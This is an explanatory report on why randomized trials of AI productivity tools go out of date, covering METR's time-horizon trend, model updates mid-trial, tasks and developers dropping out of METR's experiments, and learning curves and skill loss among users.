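| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 102 times |

The slower rate applies to the older trials. On METR's original scale, GPT-3, the model behind the customer support assistant, had a time horizon of about 9 seconds. GPT-4, the new frontier model when the working paper appeared, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, roughly 33 times as long.

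The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If that margin also applies to the 3.6-month doubling time, horizons grow about 8-fold to 13-fold in a year. However, a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that the reanalysis could not test and that might affect the trend too.

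Measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. In the task set METR introduced in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. Cotra (2026) illustrates the resulting noise in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. But the newer model's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase could have been anything from almost none to more than tenfold. METR's November update added longer tasks, partly to address this problem.

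The same proportional increase in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. From GPT-4 in 2023 to early 2025, frontier models moved through much of this easier range, so growth in the horizon probably exaggerates how quickly trials from those years went out of date.

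### Why a tenfold longer horizon is not a tenfold uplift

A time horizon describes which tasks a model can complete alone, and no fixed rule links it to uplift.

When a model's time horizon grows tenfold, its success rate on a task of fixed length rises by far less than tenfold. If β in METR's equation is 0.6, an invented but realistic value, the longer horizon adds 0.6 × log₂ 10 = 0.6 × 3.32 = 2.0 to the log-odds of success. The chance of success then rises from 50% to 88% on tasks exactly as long as the old horizon, from 88% to 98% on tasks a tenth as long, and from 12% to 50% on tasks ten times as long. A worker whose tasks are mostly short would notice fewer errors, and one with very long tasks could start delegating work that the model usually failed at a year earlier.

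METR's tasks are also easier to hand over than most work because they have clear instructions and automatic tests of success. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, so a two-hour task on its scale might take an experienced maintainer much less time. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

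AI models' success is uneven even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who can't tell beforehand which tasks it will get right have to check all of its work.

Checking is one of the parts of a job that limit the total saving. Suppose a 60-minute insurance claim consists of 24 minutes of reading and drafting, which AI can speed up, and 36 minutes of checking, telephone calls and getting a manager's approval, which it can't. If s is the share of time that AI affects and k is how many times faster it makes that share, then

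speed ratio = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Without AI, a claim takes 60 minutes, 24 of them spent on reading and drafting, so s is 0.4. An assistant that doubles the speed of reading and drafting cuts the total to 48 minutes, a speed ratio of 1.25. A new model that makes reading and drafting ten times as fast as they are without AI cuts the total to about 38 minutes, a ratio of 1.56. If reading and drafting took no time, the claim would take 36 minutes, a ratio of 1.67.

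The formula can mislead in the other direction if s changes. Once the assistant is reliable enough, the company might stop requiring a manager's approval for simple claims, which would remove part of the 36 minutes. Uplift could then stay flat through several new models and jump with the next one. A small improvement in AI may therefore make a trial result outdated when a larger one did not, if the small one leads people to change how they work.

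Some evidence suggests that the length of tasks AI can do in ordinary work grows more slowly than METR's benchmark time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths in data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI with horizons extrapolated from METR's. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. The exact multiples deserve little weight, because Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability. Impossible tasks in the companies' data could also make AI look worse than it is. But the gap is large enough that it is unsafe to scale up an old trial's results by the growth in METR's time horizon.

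### Updates during a trial

A model can also change while a trial is still collecting data. Providers update models, safety filters and tools such as web search, often without telling users. Paskov and colleagues consider this failure of intervention fidelity the problem most specific to trials of this kind of AI, since a drug's composition doesn't change during a medical trial.

In an interview, one specialist described how public models changed during the planning of a cybersecurity study. The models could at first run code and install programming tools. Later, a model with the same name refused more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. Updates can therefore make a tool less useful for a particular task, even while models in general improve.

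If an update reaches all participants with AI at the same time, the comparison with the control group can remain valid, but the result averages the two versions. Suppose an insurance company's assistant saves 6 minutes per claim for six weeks, then 12 minutes for six weeks after an update. If each half has the same number of claims, the trial reports a saving of 9 minutes, which neither version produced. The company could report the halves separately, but it couldn't attribute the whole increase to the update, because the handlers had six more weeks of practice in the second half.

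Updates distort a trial's results more when they reach some participants before others than when they reach everyone at once. If the new version reaches head office first and most senior staff work there, senior staff will seem to benefit more from AI than junior staff, but part of the difference will come from the version they used. Paskov and colleagues class this as a threat to internal validity, because the participants are no longer receiving the same treatment.

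When a model is upgraded during a trial that gives people the tool at different times, comparing early and late starters also mixes the effect of practice with the effect of the better model. GitHub, for example, announced an upgraded model for Copilot in February 2023, during the trial at Microsoft. Developers who had started in the autumn had used the old model for months, while anyone who started after the upgrade used only the new one.

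The longer a trial runs, the more likely the provider is to update the model partway through. An update is unlikely during a two-hour laboratory task but can easily happen during a three-month workplace trial. Providers could prevent the problem by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends.

### What a report has to record

Readers can only judge how outdated a result is if they know exactly what the researchers tested. Medicine already has rules for this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting clinical trials of AI that covers the algorithm's version and the policy on updates. SPIRIT-AI, a companion checklist for trial plans, requires researchers to state how they will handle updates. Both assume a treatment that mostly stays the same, which suits a program that reads X-rays better than it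 suits a commercial chatbot.

Reports on trials of AI at work often leave out the model version, the prompts or the settings. A product name such as "Copilot" or "ChatGPT" is too vague, because one name can cover many models over the years. A useful record includes the provider's full version identifier, any standing instructions given to the model, its safety filters, the tools it could use and how much computation it could use on each request. It also includes the date of every session, so that someone who learns about an update a year later can still separate the data from before and after it.

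One specialist complained to Paskov and colleagues that AI companies' own reports on new models often leave out whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Without that information, a reader comparing two trials can't tell whether better results came from a better model or from more time.

### Which findings age slowly

The size of an effect depends directly on the model, so estimates of it go out of date quickly. Patterns in the results, such as which tasks benefit most, could last longer, and evidence from more than one generation of models supports some of them.

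Of the findings that have held as models improved, the best supported is that models do better on tasks with a checkable answer than on tasks that require judgment. METR's first work on time horizons, in March 2025, found that models did worse on messy tasks. The November 2026 update included AI research tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models thus still did worse on judgment tasks after the time horizon had grown more than twentyfold.

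Training methods are a likely explanation. Companies improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works most easily when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2024, but warned that progress might have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If so, the ranking will stay the same but the gap between the two kinds of task will grow, and an old trial would understate it.

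A list of things AI cannot do goes out of date much faster than a ranking. In the calculation with β = 0.6, the chance of success on a task ten times as long as the horizon rises from 12% to 50% in a year. A 2025 finding that AI agents left out documentation and tests therefore needs to be checked against current agents.

Less experienced workers seemed to gain more from AI in the trials of older tools, but not in Google's 2024 trial. Beginners may lose this advantage once models complete whole tasks, because the benefit could then depend on describing the task precisely and noticing mistakes in the result, which experienced workers usually do better.

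Better models will probably affect the time people spend cleaning up AI output differently from the time they spend reading it. Cleanup time depends on how many mistakes the model makes, so it should shrink as models improve. Reading time depends on how fast people read and how much text they get, so it could grow if better models produce more code. METR's 9% figure for its developers combines the two, so it can't be used to predict how total review time will change with a newer model.

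## Workers and tasks that drop out of trials

A trial of a new model needs people who are willing to do part of their work without it. By late 2025, METR was struggling to find enough programmers willing to do this. When unwilling people stay out of a trial, they create a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. The people and tasks left out are probably those that AI helps most, so the trial will tend to understate the gain from AI.

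### METR's second experiment

METR began a follow-up to its early-2025 trial in August 2025. The following February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, along with their reasons for distrusting them.

The 57 developers in the experiment had a median of 10 years' experience and supplied data on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller, newer and less mature. The procedure was the same as in the first trial, but many developers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a task with little supervision. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50.

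Allowing AI changed completion time by −18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval −38% to +9%), a speed ratio of 1.22. The change for the new recruits was −4% (−15% to +9%), a ratio of 1.04. Both intervals include zero, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

Chance is less likely to explain the whole change from +19% in the first trial to −18% in the second. A rough calculation from the two confidence intervals, treating the estimates as independent, puts the gap at about 2.3 times its standard error. But better AI is only one possible reason for the change. Only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, they worked for a third of the earlier pay, and some developers in the new experiment took the coin toss into account when choosing their tasks.

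METR (2026) called the data an unreliable signal of how AI now affects productivity. Based on conversations with participants, its researchers thought AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but they considered the data very weak evidence of how much more. A commentary, *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), objected to posts that left out this warning and presented the 18% figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) made a somewhat stronger claim than the original account, saying that the new data suggested "material acceleration" from recent models.

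### Refused, withheld and unfinished work

The experiment lost data at three points. Some developers refused to take part, or stopped, because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, so METR lacked the developers who expected the most from AI. This had hardly been a problem in the first trial. Becker and colleagues heard no such objection while recruiting, although one developer later said they probably wouldn't take part again for this reason.

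Developers who did take part could still withhold tasks. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The survey result does not show how much work was missing, because it measures the share of developers who withheld any tasks. A developer who withheld one task in fifty counts the same as one who withheld half.

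The lower pay probably made withholding more common. Suppose a developer values an hour at $150, and AI would cut a two-hour task to one hour. Outside the experiment, the developer can use AI and finish in an hour, at a cost of $150. Inside it, the coin toss may rule out AI, so the task takes an hour and a half on average. Pay of $50 an hour reduces the developer's cost to $100 an hour, so the total is again $150. The developer would have a financial reason to withhold any task on which AI should save more than half the time. Pay of $150 an hour would cover the full cost and remove that reason. METR thought developers' rising expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut, but both lead developers to withhold the same tasks.

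Refusing and withholding both happen before the coin toss, so they reduce external validity but not internal validity. The comparison between tasks with and without AI is still fair for the tasks that remain. However, some developers were less likely to finish a task after the toss assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. That reduces internal validity, because the two groups of finished tasks are no longer alike.

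For example, suppose four tasks take 1, 1, 2 and 8 hours without AI, and a similar set takes half as long with it. The averages are 3 hours and 1.5 hours. If developers give up on the 8-hour task when they can't use AI, the average without AI falls to 80 minutes. The average with AI is still 90 minutes, so a tool that halves the time each task takes seems to slow people down by 12.5%. METR's adjustment for forecast difficulty would correct this if developers had forecast that the 8-hour task would be long, but not if it had looked short and turned out to be long, and people are most tempted to abandon tasks of that kind.

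Unfinished tasks had little influence on the first trial's result. Developers failed to complete 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it, and AI still slowed those who had no such tasks by 21%. Developers also chose to drop another 24 tasks, most often because a task was too hard, and told the researchers that the ban on AI was not the reason.

### How much the missing work matters

If w is the share of work that the trial leaves out, then

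overall change = (1 − w) × change on included tasks + w × change on excluded tasks

This is the same calculation as reweighting familiar and unfamiliar tasks, except that the trial measured the change only on included tasks. The change on excluded tasks and their share of the work are guesses.

Suppose AI cuts completion time by 6% on the tasks included in a trial, and the excluded tasks make up a fifth of the work. If AI would cut completion time on the excluded tasks by 60%, the overall reduction is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 60% = 16.8%, almost three times the trial's figure. If it would cut their completion time by only 10%, the overall reduction is 6.8%, close to the trial's figure. The table shows the results for other invented values.

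| Change on excluded tasks | 10% of work excluded | 20% of work excluded | 40% of work excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | −4.4% | −2.8% | +0.4% |
| −10% | −6.4% | −6.8% | −7.6% |
| −30% | −8.4% | −10.8% | −15.6% |
| −60% | −11.4% | −16.8% | −27.6% |
| −90% | −14.4% | −22.8% | −39.6% |

As in reweighting, each task's share is its share of working time without AI, so withholding a few long tasks can have a disproportionate effect. For example, a developer might submit nine two-hour tasks and withhold one like the task described to METR, which takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. The withheld task is one of ten, but it accounts for 20 of the 38 hours the work would take without AI, or 53%. If AI saves 6% on the other nine, it cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, a change of −50%, but the trial would report −6% because it includes only those nine.

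METR was somewhat reassured that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The example shows that the bias can still be large if the withheld tasks are long. The developer would also not notice the imbalance in an ordinary week of using AI, because the withheld task would take only 2 of about 19 working hours.

### A reanalysis of the published data

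A pseudonymous blogger used METR's released data to look for signs of how different the missing work might be. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a change of −6% for all developers together. The estimated change was −12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and −5% on the rest.

TFD compared developers using a mixed-effects model, which gives each person a separate estimate but pulls it towards the average when there is little data on that person. The average change in this model was −7%, and the developer who seemed to benefit most had a change of −25%.

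TFD then guessed at the effect of the missing work by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were absent, and that both resembled the most favourable cases in the data. In rounded figures, the two kinds of task differ by 7 percentage points, so an average developer's missing tasks would show −13%. Averaging that with the observed −6% gives −9.5%. For the developer with the largest gain, the same step averages −25% and −32% to give −28.5%. The average of the two types of developer is then about −19%, while TFD's own figure, from unrounded estimates, is a saving of 20%.

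A 20% time saving is a speed ratio of 1.25, compared with 1.06 for the observed 6%. TFD deliberately leaned towards large effects, for instance choosing the one-hour cut-off partly because it widened the gap between tasks, and did not present the 20% as a best guess. The reanalysis also gives no confidence intervals, and the 7-point difference between subsets of the data may well be noise. The assumption that half of everything is missing goes beyond the minority that METR described.

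Even so, the gain from AI could be larger than 20%. The largest gain among people who agreed to work without AI may be smaller than the typical gain among those who refused. The data also contain no tasks that developers considered too painful to submit, so they cannot show whether AI would have saved 30% or 90% on such tasks. TFD acknowledges that no calculation on the observed tasks can truly correct for the missing ones.

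### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR considered its estimate likely to be a lower bound on the time AI saves these developers. By the formula, this holds whenever AI saves more time on the excluded work than on the included work, even if the saving on the excluded work is not large.

But developers chose which tasks to withhold based on how much time they expected AI to save, and in the first trial their expectations were badly wrong. If their expectations were no more accurate this time, AI may not have saved much time on the tasks they withheld.

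But developers can be wrong about the size of the effect and still know which tasks AI helps with more. The first trial contains evidence that they did. Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much time developers had expected AI to save. AI caused no slowdown on tasks with an expected saving of 33% or more, and the slowdown grew steadily as the expected saving fell. If developers had withheld that top group, the measured slowdown would have been larger. Assuming that the group made up a third of the work and that AI had exactly no effect on it, the remaining tasks would need an average slowdown of about 28% to produce the overall 19%. TFD's estimates for the second experiment also show a larger saving on the tasks where developers expected more.

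Even if developers could not predict at all which tasks AI would help with, the lower bound would still roughly hold, because the withheld tasks would resemble the others on average and leaving them out would cause little bias. The experiment would overstate the gain only if developers tended to withhold tasks on which AI helped less than usual.

The true average saving could be smaller than the measured one if people withheld many tasks because the work is unpleasant without AI, and not because AI makes it faster. A dull clean-up job might take an hour either way, but a developer who can give it to an agent will be reluctant to risk having to do it by hand. In the first trial, some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using the code editor Cursor after the study even though AI had slowed most of them down.

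There is less evidence about the developers who refused to take part. METR infers from their optimism that they benefit more from AI, but optimism was a poor guide in the first trial. Still, people who have reorganized their work around agents have had more chance to learn what agents do well. It seems more likely than not that they gain more than average, but no comparison of the two groups' working times supports this.

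The lower bound also concerns only the direction of the selection bias. Sampling error remains, and the confidence interval for the new recruits extends to a 9% slowdown. METR's view is probably right for the withheld tasks and plausible for the missing developers. It gives a forecaster reason to expect a time saving larger than 4% or 18%, but no way to choose between 20% and 60%.

### Time spent with several agents

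Measuring how long tasks took was a separate problem. Agents can work for long periods without supervision, and developers told METR that they often did something unrelated in the meantime, which made it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

Suppose a task takes 75 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, the agent works for 50 minutes, and the developer spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task still takes 75 minutes from start to finish, but the developer works for only 25 of them, 67% less than by hand. The total time matters to someone waiting for a bug fix, but the developer's working time is closer to the cost of the labour.

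Becker and colleagues asked developers to report only active time. This choice hardly mattered in early 2025, because developers spent only about 4% of their time waiting for AI on tasks where they could use it. When waits are long, a developer who reports clock time for several overlapping tasks counts the same hour more than once, which makes AI look slower than it is. Reporting only active time can make AI look faster than it is if it leaves out the time lost switching between tasks.

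Running tasks in parallel can also distort the comparison. If a developer uses the 50-minute wait to work on a task where AI is not allowed, and keeps stopping to check on the agent, that task takes longer than it should, which exaggerates the benefit of AI. But banning AI on half of the tasks also leaves fewer to run side by side, so the experiment may miss part of what a developer gains by supervising several agents at once.

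METR judged the timing problem less serious than the selection effects, but it has probably become more serious since. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, reports that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday. This figure measures how long agents ran and doesn't show that staff worked 3.14 times as fast, since people may discard some of the agents' work or need time to check it.

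Records of agents' sessions offer another way to measure the time. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The analysis software, *Coding Agent Transcript Analysis Pipeline*, estimates how long a person was actively guiding the agent and adjusts that time for overlapping sessions.

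The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, and running more agents at once may have contributed to the higher values. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. Transcripts cover only work that somebody chose to give to an agent, and the trial underrepresents that work, so the two have nearly opposite selection problems.

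### When AI changes what people work on

Some developers also told METR that they now attempted different tasks that suited agents. Working times alone can't show how much developers gain from this change. Suppose a developer uses an agent to build a testing tool in 2 hours that would have taken 20 by hand. Without AI, the developer would never have built the tool and would have spent those 2 hours fixing a small bug. The 18 hours "saved" are hours that nobody would have worked. The gain is the difference in value between the tool and the bug fix, which could be large or close to zero.

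Such cases seem increasingly common. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce 7,524 pull requests made to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex from April 2025 to June 2026. On a small but growing share of contributors' working days, one person produced work that, by these estimates, would take more than 24 hours without AI. Nobody could have done that work in a day without AI, so an ordinary working day is a poor comparison for it.

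The quality of the finished work could differ too. Some of METR's developers wrote different amounts of documentation or tests depending on whether they could use AI. Measuring time per task counts the extra work as a delay if AI leads someone to add tests they would otherwise have skipped, and counts the time saved as a gain if AI leads them to accept worse code.

### Why the problem grows as AI improves

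As AI improves, workers lose more by working without it, so more of them refuse to take part in trials and more tasks drop out of them. The measured effect can then stay flat while the true effect grows.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. The developer correctly predicts how much time AI would save on each task and withholds every task on which it would save more than half. Half is the break-even point in the earlier example with pay of $50 an hour. The savings in this table are invented.

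| Model | Time saved on each of the ten tasks (%) | Tasks withheld | True change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0, 0, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40 | 0 | −20% | −20% |
| Middle | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 4 | −45% | −25% |
| Late | 0, 20, 40, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90, 90 | 7 | −62% | −20% |

The true speed ratio rises from 1.25 to 2.63 over the three trials, while the measured ratio goes from 1.25 to 1.33 and back to 1.25. Someone comparing the trials would conclude that progress had stopped. The tasks that remain in the last trial are mostly those on which AI still does little, so adding more developers would make the measured ratio more precise without bringing it closer to the true one.

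Higher pay would bring some tasks back, but the rate needed rises with the share of time AI saves. For the developer in the example, who values an hour at $150, a rate of $50 an hour is enough for a task on which AI saves half the time, but the break-even rate is about $123 when it saves 90%. Higher pay also has less effect on someone who finds working without AI intolerable. One of METR's developers compared going back to it with walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

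If a trial randomized developers instead of tasks, each person would use AI for everything or for nothing and would have no reason to withhold particular tasks. But some people would have to give up AI entirely, and METR expects that more would refuse to take part. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI and comparing an older model with a newer one.

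## Inexperienced users and short trials

Many trial participants are new to the AI tool they use. If people get more out of a tool with practice, a trial of beginners measures the low end of its benefit, and the average benefit depends on how long the trial lasts. A short trial can also make AI look too good, because enthusiasm for a new tool may fade and some drawbacks appear only months later.

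### A learning curve in numbers

Suppose an insurance claim takes 60 minutes without AI. A handler who has just received an assistant takes 65 minutes, because writing requests and checking answers is slower than the familiar routine. A fully practised handler takes 40. If half of the remaining difference disappears every six weeks, the time after w weeks of practice is

time with AI = 40 + 25 × 2^(−w/6)

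| Weeks of practice | Time per claim with AI | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 minutes | +8% |
| 6 | 52.5 minutes | −13% |
| 12 | 46.3 minutes | −23% |
| 26 | 41.2 minutes | −31% |

A four-week trial of this assistant would show no effect, because the slow first two weeks would cancel out the faster third and fourth, leaving the average at 60 minutes. A six-month trial would show an average of 48 minutes (−20%), and its last four weeks alone would average 42 minutes (−31%). Someone who saw only the two overall averages might conclude that the longer trial had tested a better tool.

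Real learning may be less smooth. Hours of use probably matter more than weeks, so a handler who uses the assistant only on Fridays will improve slowly. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), which describes a randomized trial of AI for training workers, lists the skills involved, including writing precise requests and checking the output. Checking may take longer to learn, because people often discover an AI's mistakes long after accepting them.

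Few experiments last long enough to trace such a curve. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, note that many measure performance within a single session. The longer ones they cite include a six-week trial at a bank and a three-week randomized trial whose researchers recommended that future studies last six months to a year.

### Experience with the tool in METR's trial

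Inexperience is an obvious possible explanation for the slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial. Before the trial, nearly all the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor, the code editor most of them worked in during the trial. The researchers gave them basic live training and checked that they could use Cursor to edit their own code and undo its changes.

Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers with and without earlier experience of Cursor. The result also changed little when they excluded up to the first eight tasks each developer completed with AI allowed. This is evidence against the idea that developers were slower only because they needed a few days to learn the basics. But eight tasks of about two hours each is only about 16 hours of practice. Developers completed an average of 8.5 AI-allowed tasks, so the estimate without the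 first eight depends on the few who did many more.

The researchers also grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had spent using Cursor, before and during the trial. Up to 50 hours, more experience did not clearly reduce the slowdown. Only one developer had more than 50 hours, and that developer took about 25% less time when AI was allowed. The newsletter article *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, from The Pragmatic Engineer, identifies the developer as Quentin Anthony, a PhD student, and gives a larger figure of 38%.

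After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. Adding their tasks to the group above 50 hours reduces that group's estimated speedup from about 25% to about zero. Becker and colleagues explained this in a footnote but left the original chart unchanged.

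Two developers with opposite results cannot show whether long practice helps. They worked on different tasks, and either might have had the same result with much less experience. Even the comparisons between larger groups could miss a substantial effect. Suppose half of the trial's tasks came from beginners who took 19% longer with AI, and half from experienced users who took 10% less time. A rough calculation from the trial's confidence interval suggests that a difference this large would not be statistically significant more than half the time.

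The trial has almost no data on people with hundreds of hours of practice. One of the researchers agreed, in a reply on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that some skills might emerge only after that much use.

Learning to use AI also takes time during a trial. Developers who said they were experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, slowed down more than those who used it normally, although the difference was too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. An hour spent trying out a new feature adds to the time measured for work with AI, while the benefit may come after the trial ends.

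### Evidence from longer use

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Anthropic's AI model Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. In one week of February 2026, the longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points when the report compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, and 4 points when it also adjusted for the model, the country and the type of use.

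Newer models cannot explain this difference, because all the conversations took place in the same week. It could be a selection effect, since people who signed up early may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got little from Claude may have left. The Pragmatic Engineer surveyed about 200 software engineers, and those who did not use AI tools commonly said they had tried them, been disappointed and stopped. Another limitation is that Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The result fits a modest benefit from practice, but sign-up date is a crude measure of how much someone has practised.

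Studies that follow the same people over time avoid comparing early adopters with latecomers. In the customer support study, the gain appeared by the second month after workers received the assistant and then remained stable. Choosing among suggested replies takes little practice, so that tool may have been quick to learn. Deciding which work to hand to an AI agent, and how to check it, is probably harder to learn.

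Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill followed 16,223 developers for 43 weeks and compared each with themselves, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people. According to Engineering Enablement's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, developers completed about 40% more pull requests per hour of coding in the weeks when they used GitHub Copilot most than in weeks when they did not use it. This comparison measures the effect of using Copilot more in a given week, not the effect of having used it for longer. Developers may also use it most in weeks when their work suits it.

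Experiments that train some participants provide more direct evidence that skill matters. *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam with no AI, with optional access to a language model, or with optional access after about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. Access without training did not improve scores, but trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with access, roughly a third of a letter grade.

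A trial of untrained students would therefore have found no benefit from the same model. Trained students may have done better partly because more of them chose to use the model and partly because they used it better. A trial with a ten-minute lesson also can't measure how much someone would gain from a year of practice.

### Practice and better tools

In a long study, researchers have to separate the effects of practice from those of improvements in the tool. The time saving among the returning developers in METR's second experiment could reflect more practice, better agents or the tasks they chose. Even users may be unable to tell what changed. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, Ruby describes recently discovering a feature of Cursor without knowing whether it was new.

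A company can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of practice by giving the assistant to some people later. Suppose claims handlers who start in January take 65 minutes per claim with the assistant. By July, after a model upgrade, they take 40. Comparable handlers who first receive the assistant in July take 55. The upgrade then accounts for 10 of the 25 minutes that the first group saved per claim, and practice accounts for the other 15. The calculation fails if the July starters are not comparable, for example because they have used a similar chatbot at home.

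*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimated how AI tools changed the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. It compared each person who adopted a tool with a similar user in the same week one year earlier. Tools that complete code as people type raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

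The effects jumped when major models launched. Practice alone would not produce that timing, so better tools probably account for an important part of the growth. Practice could still have contributed, especially if people had to learn new ways of working before they could benefit from a new model.

Work also changes over time for reasons unrelated to AI. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used long-run logs from code editors and found that both users and non-users of AI typed more characters over time, though the increase was larger among users. A study of users alone would have attributed their whole increase to AI. Typing is also a doubtful measure of productivity when AI writes part of the code.

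### Loss of skill without AI

A growing gap between work with and without AI can also mean that people have become worse at working without it. Suppose a handler takes 60 minutes per claim without AI and 50 with it, a speed ratio of 1.20. After a year of relying on the assistant, the handler still takes 50 minutes with it but needs 70 without. The ratio has risen to 1.40 and the reduction in completion time has grown from 17% to 29%, although the handler is no faster with AI than before.

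Becker and colleagues raise this possibility for developers with long experience of AI. It mainly affects trials that randomize tasks, because the same people work both with and without the tool. If a trial instead randomizes people who have never used AI, the control group has no habit of using AI to give up. Researchers can check for this problem by tracking completion times without AI as well as the ratio.

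The right comparison depends on the question. A company deciding whether to cancel its licences needs to know how its staff would perform now without the assistant, including the effect of any skill they have lost. A forecaster estimating how much AI has sped up research needs the original 60 minutes as the baseline.

The evidence on learning and skill is mixed, and much of it comes from students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment where undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with or without AI and then took tests unaided. Access to AI raised immediate scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain remained a week later. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that early use of AI did not reduce later understanding of the legal principles in a trial with about 100 law students.

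In other experiments, large gains with AI disappeared when people worked without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reviews a ten-session trial in which 69 young beginners learned Python, some with OpenAI's Codex. Codex improved its users' performance during training by 1.67 standard deviations, but they did no better than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards. Franco and colleagues (2026) gave 572 students a short lesson in Esperanto. Those with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions, and neither free access nor access with written guidance improved their exam scores.

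These experiments mostly test whether people fail to learn something new, rather than whether they lose a skill they already have. *Generative AI at work*, a study of customer support agents, is closer to ordinary work. It found that the assistant helped agents learn, and that during outages the gains were larger for agents who had used it for longer. If using AI helps people work better without it, a trial that compares the same people with and without AI will understate the tool's benefit. Experienced programmers who delegate most of their coding could still lose skill, but none of these results measures that directly.

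### Novelty and expectations

People may work harder or more attentively when they first get a new tool, so part of the measured gain may disappear once they are used to it. Participants usually know whether they have AI, whereas a drug trial can use a placebo to hide who gets the drug. Paskov and colleagues therefore warn that results can reflect what users expect of AI as well as what it can do. High expectations can also hurt performance, as may have happened in METR's first trial.

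Interest in AI seems to outlast a first session. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave some of 453 professionals ChatGPT for writing tasks. It cut the time they took by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. Two weeks later, those professionals were twice as likely as the control group to use ChatGPT in their jobs, and two months later they were 1.6 times as likely. The ratio could have fallen because some of them lost interest or because the control group had started using ChatGPT too.

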